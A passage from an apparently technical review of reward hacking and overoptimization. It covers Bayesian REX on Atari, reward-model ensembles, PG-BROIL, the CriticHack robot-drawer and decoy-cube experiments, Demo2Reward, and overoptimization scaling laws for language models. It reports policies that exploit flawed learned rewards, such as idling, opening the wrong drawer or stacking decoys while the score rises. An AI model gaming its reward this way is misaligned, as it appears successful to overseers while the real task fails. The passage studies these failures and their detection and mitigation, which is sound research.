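| C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,828.5 | 2,389.9 | 0.019 |
| D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 | 2,965.0 | 0.019 |
| Do nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994.0 | 0.001 |

Doing nothing has the highest predicted mean but a score of zero. Its mean is high because it lasts almost 100,000 steps, even though it earns only about 0.001 per step, compared with 0.019 for policy D (last column). The 5th percentile reveals the problem, because under some plausible weightings each idle step has a reward of about −0.016.

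The researchers built this false positive themselves rather than finding it with a learning algorithm. Policies trained on the Bayesian REX rewards played Beam Rider well, averaging over 5,500 points, while the best demonstration scored 1,332. Discounting may explain why these policies did not stop acting. The returns in the table are undiscounted sums. With a discount factor of 0.99, a common setting, an endless reward of 0.001 per step adds up to only 0.1, while 0.019 per step adds up to 1.9.

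Comparing policies over equal lengths would also have exposed the idle policy. Over 2,965 steps at its average rates, it would have a predicted mean of about 3 and a 5th percentile of about −46, so the mean alone would rank it last. Brown and colleagues found the same effect with human players in Space Invaders. A player who hid behind a barrier and never shot had a predicted mean of 83.0, higher than the 56.2 of a player who scored 315 points but died sooner. Over the first 600 steps, the hiding player's predicted mean was slightly lower, at 32.4 against 34.6.

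### Lower bounds that point the wrong way

The results are less encouraging for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to break bricks. The idle policy never releases the ball. The table also includes a policy trained on the single most probable weighting. Brown and colleagues then added two recordings to the demonstrations, ranking the one from that policy best and the one from the idle policy worst. The last two columns give the predictions after this change.

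| Policy | Game score | Mean | 5th percentile | Mean, two recordings added | 5th percentile, two recordings added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| D | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Trained on the learned reward | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

Before the additions, the best policy had a far lower 5th percentile than the do-nothing policy. Brown and colleagues explain that no demonstration scored more than 32, so the rankings gave no evidence about hitting the upper bricks. High uncertainty indicates unfamiliar behaviour, which can still be excellent. Choosing the policy with the highest lower bound would select policy D, which scored about a tenth as much as the best one.

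In Seaquest, the lower bound did not expose the idle policy. That policy scored nothing, yet its 5th percentile was 842.5, compared with 25.3 for policy D. Dividing by length does not help, because both policies have a predicted mean of about 0.025 per step. After Brown and colleagues added one ranked recording of 3,000 idle steps, the idle policy's 5th percentile fell to −578.2. They could make this correction only because they already suspected the idle policy for reasons other than the original lower bound.

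A trained policy is a harder test, and Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, tried this with an earlier version of the method, whose encoder learned from the ranking loss alone. In Beam Rider, they trained a policy on the average of the sampled rewards. Its lower bound (the 5th percentile) was 61.2, compared with 9.6 for policy D, but it scored 878.7 points in the game and policy D scored 2,618.5. Longer episodes explain only part of the difference in lower bounds, since the trained policy's bound was also more than twice as high per step. Optimizing the mean had raised the lower bound too, so the bound did not show that the policy was worse. Brown and Niekum did not describe how the policy played, so it is unclear what behaviour earned the reward.

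The additional losses in the 2020 version improved the scores on this game considerably, but they were not enough without the rankings. When Brown and colleagues dropped the ranking loss, policies scored fewer than 200 points in Beam Rider and zero in the racing game Enduro. The losses for reconstruction, dynamics and time alone had not produced features that could be weighted and summed into a reward for good play.

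Optimization found one clear exploit. A policy trained with an earlier version of Bayesian REX learned to press left and right alternately, which kept its ship safely between two of the enemies' firing lanes. It scored 2.2 points over 2,000 steps. Under the final version's rewards, its 5th percentile was 10.2, compared with 19.5 for a policy trained on the true score. The final version therefore ranked the exploit correctly, but the policy had learned to exploit a different encoder, and the comparison doesn't show whether the rewards built on that encoder would have given the policy widely different values.

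### What disagreement can detect

The gripper example shows when a lower bound can help. Suppose the encoder keeps both the gripper's position x and the object's position y, and the reward for a final state is x cos θ + y sin θ, so the weight vector always has length 1. The demonstrations all lie on the diagonal, where the gripper and object move together. Ranking them establishes only that states further along the diagonal are better, which is true for every θ between −45° and 135°. Some of these rewards depend only on the gripper's position, some depend only on the object's, and some penalize moving the gripper alone.

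The table compares the finished state (1,1) with the false positive (2,0) when all remaining values of θ are equally likely. In the second row, a person has also ranked the finished state above the false positive.

| Encoder and rankings | (1,1), mean | (1,1), 5th percentile | (2,0), mean | (2,0), 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps x and y, demonstrations only | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.90 | −1.18 |
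| Keeps x and y, one failure ranked | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0 | −1.30 |
| Keeps only (x + y)/√2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

With demonstrations alone, the 5th percentile separates success from failure, but the mean doesn't. Adding one ranked failure also separates the means, much as the extra recordings did in Breakout and Seaquest.

The last row shows a failure that uncertainty cannot expose. If an encoder maps a failure and an expert state to the same φ, then w · φ is the same for both under every w, so all 200,000 weightings would give them equal rewards. Replacing the weighted sum with a more complicated network would not separate them, because the network would receive identical inputs. Any uncertainty penalty computed from the embedding would also be the same for both. Ranking the failure below the expert state would not help either, because no reward built on that encoder can satisfy the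 ranking.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds depend on good features, and they leave for future work the problem of detecting when the encoder has dropped a relevant feature.

### Ensembles with separate encoders

An ensemble avoids this limit if its members have their own encoders and those encoders differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the rewards R₁ to R_k of its members:

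- the mean;
- the minimum, which they call worst-case optimization;
- the mean minus λ times the variance, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimization.

A related choice, the lower confidence bound, subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation instead.

In the gripper example, the gripper-only and object-only encoders both give a reward of −1 at the start. Once the gripper has moved alone to (1,0), the gripper-only encoder gives 0 and the object-only encoder still gives −1. The mean rises from −1 to −0.5, so the agent still gains by leaving the object behind. Using the minimum removes this incentive because it stays at −1. The variance at (1,0) is 0.25, so a variance penalty removes the incentive only if λ is at least 2. The two encoders always agree on the diagonal, so correct behaviour is not penalised.

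If both have instead learned x + y from the same demonstrations, all three formulas give the full reward at (2,0).

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles on language models, where the reward model scores written answers. They trained five small reward models on the preferences of a much larger "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgment, and then optimized a language model against the five. In one method, best-of-n sampling, the language model writes up to 12,500 answers and the ensemble picks the highest-scoring one. When the ensemble used the minimum or the variance penalty, there was no overoptimization, even with a quarter of the preference labels wrong. When it used the plain mean, the wrong labels did lead to overoptimization.

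Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Both conservative formulas reduced it, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for departing from the original language model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

The five models started from the same pretrained network and used the same data, differing only in the order of the data and the initial weights of the final layer. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles generalized better when their members also came from separate pretraining runs. Even those ensembles did not stop all reward hacking, because in some cases every member made similar errors. This is the language-model counterpart of several encoders all learning x + y. *Helping or Herding?* also reports that reward models with similar performance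 on familiar data can give very different rewards, like the gripper-only and object-only encoders.

Later work has mostly tried to make ensembles more efficient or more varied. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes one shared network with three separate linear output layers, similar to Bayesian REX with three weightings. It performed about as well as three complete models under reinforcement learning. However, *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles protected better against reward hacking when their members differed through small trainable additions inside the network (LoRA) than when they differed only in a linear output layer. Variation inside the network matters for embeddings because it can change what information each member discards.

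None of these language-model studies tests a reward based on distance to an expert's embedding. The nearest test is in the Bayesian REX paper, where Brown and colleagues also trained an ensemble of five complete reward networks on the Atari demonstrations, each with its own starting weights and sample of short clips. The ensemble gave the do-nothing policy the lowest predicted mean in all five games, including Seaquest, where Bayesian REX had rated it far too highly.

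The Seaquest result may have come from a different error. The ensemble rated policy A, the weakest of the four saved policies, above the other three, and its predictions fell as episodes got longer. Policy D's prediction was lower than policy A's by about 0.33 for each extra step it survived, and the idle policy's was lower by about 0.20 per extra step. The ensemble therefore ranked the idle policy last because its episodes were so long, not because it rated each idle step worse than a step of play. An agent trained on the ensemble's reward in Seaquest scored zero.

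Brown and colleagues also tried dropout, which approximates an ensemble by switching off random parts of one network. Its lower bound exposed the idle policy in Beam Rider and Space Invaders but often failed in the other games. In Seaquest, it gave the idle policy a 5th percentile of 10,478.5, compared with 214.2 for policy D. Training on the dropout model's reward still produced the highest Beam Rider score of any method, 7,243.1. A reward that scores one hand-built policy very inaccurately can therefore still train a good policy.

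### Training against the lower tail

Bayesian REX uses the lower bound to inspect finished policies. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, made it part of the training objective. Their method, PG-BROIL, maximizes

λ · E[v(π, R)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α[v(π, R)],

where v(π, R) is the return of policy π under reward function R. E is the average over all the sampled reward functions. CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average over only the worst ones for that policy, which are the worst 5% when α = 0.95. In the gripper example with both positions encoded, λ = 0.5 and α = 0.95 give the finished state a value of 0.48 and the false positive −0.20, although their means are equal.

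PG-BROIL builds on *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020), which optimized the same combination by linear programming, but only for problems with discrete states and known dynamics. PG-BROIL runs the current policy, computes its return under every sampled reward function, and gives more weight to the functions in the tail when it updates the policy. With λ = 0.8 and α = 0.95, a function in the tail counts six times as much as an equally probable one outside it.

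PG-BROIL applies the risk measure to a policy's whole return, which is less pessimistic than taking the minimum at every step. Suppose one reward function gives 1 and then 0, and another gives 0 and then 1. The minimums at each step add up to 0, but the policy's return is 1 under either function.

Javed and colleagues tested PG-BROIL on a simulated robot that had to pick up trash in a white area and avoid the surrounding grey area. They ranked three pairs of human demonstrations, which left many reward functions plausible. In a second task, an arm had to reach a target, and the demonstrations never showed the arm entering an uncertain region. The table compares PG-BROIL with behavioural cloning, GAIL, a method that learns a single reward from preferences, and a policy trained on the average of Bayesian REX's sampled rewards.

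| Method | Trash collected | Steps in grey area | Steps at target | Steps in uncertain region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 39.9 | 11.3 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Single learned reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Bayesian REX, average reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |

Javed and colleagues inspected the single learned reward for the trash task and found a small positive weight on being in the white area. They suspect that the policy collected reward mostly by staying there, as an idle Atari agent would by staying alive. Many of the reward functions sampled for PG-BROIL gave the white area a negative weight, so staying there without collecting trash scored badly under the worst of them. The paper doesn't report the failed policies' learned returns, so we can only infer the exploit from the reward's weights and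 the low trash counts.

In the reaching task, the sampled weights for the uncertain region ranged from −1 to +1 because no demonstration had shown it. Their average was positive, so the Bayesian REX policy entered the region, while PG-BROIL avoided it. The two methods' results at the target vary too much to tell apart, with standard deviations of 60 steps or more. In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9, while none of the five competing methods exceeded 1.7.

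For the trash task and Boxing, Javed and colleagues report results for the best value of λ, which was 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. A designer without access to the true reward could not choose λ by comparing true scores. Values near zero sometimes made training unstable, and in a navigation task λ = 0 gave a policy that did worse than λ = 0.2 both on average and in the tail.

All three tasks also used hand-made features, such as whether the robot was in the grey area or had just picked up trash, so the reward had access to every feature the tasks needed. Javed and colleagues left learning from raw pixels to future work. With a learned encoder, the shared-encoder limit would apply again. One version of PG-BROIL measures a policy's return relative to the expert's. For a weighted-sum reward, this relative return is w · (Φ_π − Φ_E), where w is the vector of weights and Φ_π and Φ_E are the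 summed embeddings of the policy and the expert. If a gripper moving alone produces the expert's embedding at every step, the relative return is zero for every w, and the policy has no measured risk.

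## CriticHack: task success and a specific failure rise together

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *CRITICHACK* that robot policies trained on frozen reward models can become better at a task and also more likely to fail in one particular way. The two main reward models, Robometer and RoboReward-8B, use video frames to score how well a robot has followed a written instruction, rather than measuring distance to an expert's embedding. A third model, LIV, is closer to an embedding reward because its score is the similarity between the embeddings of the final image and the instruction. Luo and colleagues also used a general formula for optimization to predict which failures training would make more common.

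### Opening the wrong drawer

In the main experiment, a simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. If it failed and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further open, Luo and colleagues counted the attempt as a "wrong-object failure". They read these outcomes from the simulator's state, which the reward models never received.

The initial policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test episodes and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned it for 5,040 episodes per run, using Robometer's estimated probability of success as the reward. In control runs, the reward was the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The last row shows a repair described below.

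| Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| Simulator's completion signal | 5 | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |
| Re-rendered Robometer | 3 | +14.1 ± 4.1 | +1.9 ± 3.7 |

Task success and wrong-object failures both rose in all five Robometer runs. Wrong-object failures ended 9.2 ± 3.8 points higher than in the control runs. With three more runs for each reward, the difference was 8.3 ± 3.3 points. The initial policy, task and training procedure were the same, so the reward caused the difference.

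Robometer's average score rose along with success, so a plot of the two would have shown no sign of overoptimization. The harm is visible only in comparison with the control runs. Over all eight runs per reward, Robometer training produced 4.5 ± 3.3 points less success than the control.

Luo and colleagues also ran the policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials each for the initial policy, the Robometer policies and the control policies. Wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3% of trials with the initial policy, 24.2% with the Robometer policies and 10.0% with the control policies. The Robometer rate was 14.2 points higher than the control rate, with an interval from about 4 to 25 points. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer, but the interval for that change includes zero. The hardware trials therefore give stronger evidence that wrong-object failures increased than that success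 did.

### Why Robometer looked accurate

AUROC, a common measure of a reward model's accuracy, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the initial policy's episodes, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850, but only 0.539 when the failures were limited to wrong-object failures.

The overall figure doesn't show this weakness because only 72 of the 424 failures (17%) were wrong-object failures. Robometer separated the other failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.914, and in most of those the robot made little progress. Weighting the two AUROCs by their share of failures gives 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.85.

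To find the cause, Luo and colleagues rescored recorded episodes with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", all the scores fell almost to zero. With "open the top drawer", episodes where the robot had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.747, while those where it had opened the top one averaged 0.602. Robometer could distinguish opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but could not tell which drawer the instruction named. This resembles the state entanglement that Huang and colleagues described for instructions that share most of their words. RoboReward-8B had the same problem, so an ensemble of the two models would have had little disagreement to penalize.

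### How optimization changes the mix of outcomes

The formula behind the predictions assumes that training maximizes the reward r minus a penalty for departing from the initial policy π₀:

E_π[r] − β · D(π ‖ π₀).

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and a larger β means a stronger penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the best policy then gives each rollout τ the probability

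π*(τ) = π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this expression into the objective turns it into β log Z − β · D(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence in the second is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*.

Optimization therefore multiplies the probability of every rollout by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. An outcome becomes more common if its average multiplier is above the average for all rollouts. When the penalty is strong, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so the condition is that the outcome's mean score exceeds the overall mean. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia found the same condition in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) for language models that learn to agree with a user's false beliefs.

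The next table applies the formula to the drawer policy's initial shares, using an invented score for each outcome and a β of 0.5.

| Outcome | Initial share | Score | exp(score/β) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.60 | 3.32 | 28% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.55 | 3.00 | 21% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 51% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both score above the initial mean of 0.32, so both become more common while other failures become less common. These failures increase even though every success in this example outscores every wrong-object failure. The real scores were similar, with Robometer giving successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all episodes.

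As the penalty weakens, the average score of the policy's rollouts rises, and an outcome keeps becoming more common only while it scores above that average. In the example, wrong-object failures peak at about 32% when β is 0.12. At β = 0.05, they have fallen to 23% and success has reached 77%.

However, real scores vary within each outcome, and a weak penalty gives the highest individual scores the most influence. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few rare responses with very high rewards can reverse the direction of the change. Korbak and colleagues note that with no penalty, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring outputs.

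Luo and colleagues observed reward overoptimization in a restricted version of the drawer experiment. They used a different policy, for which Robometer ranked wrong-object failures above successes. They froze this policy, so training could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random noise that the policy turns into movements. In the two runs with the learning algorithm GRPO, successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4 out of 64. Wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53, while Robometer's mean score more than doubled. The reward model that caused this had raised success in the main experiment.

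### Predictions made before training

In a second task, the arm had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so it could stack the decoy instead of the target. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever cube the robot used. Luo and colleagues predicted the effect of Robometer training for three arrangements, then ran the training three times in each.

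| Arrangement | Prediction | Decoy stacked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | more decoy stacks | 20% → 69% |
| Near-red decoy first, target second | no increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy second | no increase | 18% → 0% |

In the third arrangement, Robometer did well at distinguishing the blue decoy from the target. The policy chose one position for both decoy colours, and the combined scores were higher for the target's position.

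The scores alone were not enough to make these predictions. In the second arrangement, decoy stacks averaged 0.52 and all episodes averaged 0.34, so the comparison used for the drawer task would have predicted an increase in decoy stacks. Luo and colleagues instead compared decoy stacks with target stacks, which averaged 0.73, because the policy built one in place of the other. Anyone applying the rule has to work out which outcomes replace each other, and a wrong choice can reverse the prediction.

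The proposed check before training is to run the initial policy, label each outcome, score the episodes and see whether a failure outscores the outcomes it competes with. This took 120 to 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 in a training run. The check predicted correctly in all nine studies of full fine-tuning, and Luo and colleagues made seven of those predictions before training. But it can't detect an unexpected failure, because someone has to think of a failure before labelling it.

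The formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size. For Robometer on the drawer task, it predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. For a reward from a classifier trained on labelled outcomes, it predicted a 33.3-point rise in success, about twice the measured 15.9. These calculations used the reward gain observed after training to choose β, so they could not have forecast the sizes in advance.

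### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues' fix removes the reward for moving objects that the instruction does not name. After each simulated episode, a program returns those objects to their initial positions, re-renders the video frames and gives them to the same Robometer model. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer back where it started. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61.

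As the first table shows, policies trained on these scores did about as well as those trained on the simulator's signal. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had favoured the decoy, decoy stacks fell from 20% to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. Re-rendering the frames without moving the objects back did not help.

A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre. It failed on the drawer task because the initial policy had also moved another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes. After training with this rule, the policy succeeded in only 25 of 512 episodes.

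The repair needs a simulator that can return objects to their earlier positions, although policies trained with the repair also worked on the real robot. It would not fix the gripper example, where the instruction names the only object and the encoder does not detect that the object never moved.

### What the rule implies for embedding rewards

The formula applies wherever the score comes from. In the gripper example, the finished state (1,1) and the false positive (2,0) both have a reward of 0, and the starting state has −1.41. Suppose an initial policy finishes the task in 10% of rollouts, drives the gripper alone to (2,0) in 30% and stays at the start in 60%. With β = 0.5, the shares become 23%, 69% and 8%.

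Success more than doubles, but false positives remain three times as common as successes for every β, because the two outcomes have equal rewards and therefore equal multipliers. Even with almost no penalty, success can't exceed 25%.

If successful rollouts match the expert less closely than failed ones, optimizing for closeness can reduce success. The LIV results show this with a trained policy and an embedding similarity, although the reference was an instruction rather than an expert trajectory. Luo and colleagues used the restricted training method on the stacking task. The table gives counts out of 64 episodes with the blue decoy.

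| Run | Successes before | Successes after | Decoy stacks before | Decoy stacks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO 1 | 20 | 6 | 21 | 46 |
| PPO 2 | 24 | 3 | 18 | 42 |
| GRPO 1 | 15 | 2 | 18 | 53 |
| GRPO 2 | 22 | 5 | 15 | 36 |

LIV's similarity rose in all four runs. When Luo and colleagues trained on true task completion instead, success rose to 51–63 out of 64 and the similarity fell. This is direct evidence of reward hacking, since they measured the score and the outcome for the same policies. The result depended on the scene, though. Decoy stacks did not clearly increase when the same policies faced the near-red decoy, and wrong-object failures did not clearly increase in any of six LIV runs on the drawer task.

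The rule is least useful for policies trained from scratch, which most experiments with embedding rewards use. If π₀ gives a rollout zero probability, multiplying by exp(r/β) leaves it at zero. For an untrained gripper that only jitters near its starting point, the formula therefore predicts that it will never reach (2,0), though a learning algorithm can still reach it in small, rewarded steps. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning also creates new behaviour and call the formula a first-order description. Repeating the check on later policies might catch false positives that emerge during training, but it would require new labels each time, and they did not test it.

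### Demo2Reward: rising reward without success

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The policy built on an earlier one that had learned by imitation. The agent received a reward at every step where a general vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, classified the task as complete. In five runs, the predicted reward increased during training, but the policy never completed the task.

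The model's errors on expert demonstrations suggest why. It output yes for 5.3% of clips in which the task was unfinished and 0.6% of clips in which it was finished. Over 100 steps at these rates, an agent that never finished would collect about 5.3 points, and one that stayed in the finished state would collect about 0.6. Robometer gave successes high scores, so training on the drawer task could still make successes more frequent. Here the reward gave the policy almost no incentive to finish. This explanation is an inference, because the rates come from demonstrations rather than the policy's own rollouts.

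Gumbsch and colleagues' remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction before the policy trains. A second model proposes new wording, and Demo2Reward keeps it if the reward model then makes fewer errors on clips from a few demonstrations. False positives count 100 times as much as missed successes. For the nut task, the final wording reduced the false-positive rate from 5.3% to zero and raised the share of clips showing the completed task that earned a reward to 14.9%. With one reward at the end of each episode, policies trained with Demo2Reward outperformed those trained on the other vision-language rewards in four Meta-world tasks.

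Policies trained with RoboCLIP, one of the competing methods, achieved no meaningful success. Gumbsch and colleagues found that RoboCLIP's unnormalized scores for successful videos of the same task differed by up to three orders of magnitude, so they rescaled the scores.

Demo2Reward can only remove errors that the demonstrations reveal. Early clips from an expert's run show unfinished work on the right object but no attempts on the wrong one. The paper also warns that the new wording could overfit to the few demonstrations if the visual conditions change.

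### Overoptimization curves and rare errors

Most measurements of overoptimization come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimized language models against small "proxy" reward models trained on the preferences of a large "gold" model, a setup Coste and colleagues later used in their tests. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Ibarz and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Atari games when they froze the reward model.

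With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where a and b are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). The score is back at its starting value when d is about 2.7 times as large. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those on which the proxy had trained. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train no separate reward model.

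A KL penalty did not improve the gold score the policy reached at a given distance from its starting point. It only made training settle earlier, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings. Luo and colleagues' drawer results are similar. When training began from the second starting policy, wrong-object failures had risen by a total of 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points at four successive checkpoints as the policy moved further from its starting point. Stopping sooner would have meant fewer of these failures but also less success.

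Testing the reward model more carefully in advance may not solve the problem, since Fluri and colleagues proved that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret, the shortfall from the best possible true return. The reweighting formula shows how this can happen. Suppose an initial policy succeeds in 20% of rollouts, which the reward model correctly scores as 1, and fails in an ordinary way in 79.9%, which it correctly scores as 0. The remaining 0.1% are false positives that it scores as 2 instead of 0, so the average error is only 0.002.

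| Penalty β | Success | False positives | Mean learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 0.1% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.5% | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 63% | 2.3% | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 57% | 42% | 1.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 99% | 1.99 |

The learned score rises throughout, while success rises and then collapses, as in Gao and colleagues' curves. At β = 0.5 the reward still looks useful, because success has tripled and false positives are rare. The check before training could easily miss this problem too, because there is about a 60% chance that 512 rollouts of the initial policy would contain no false positives.
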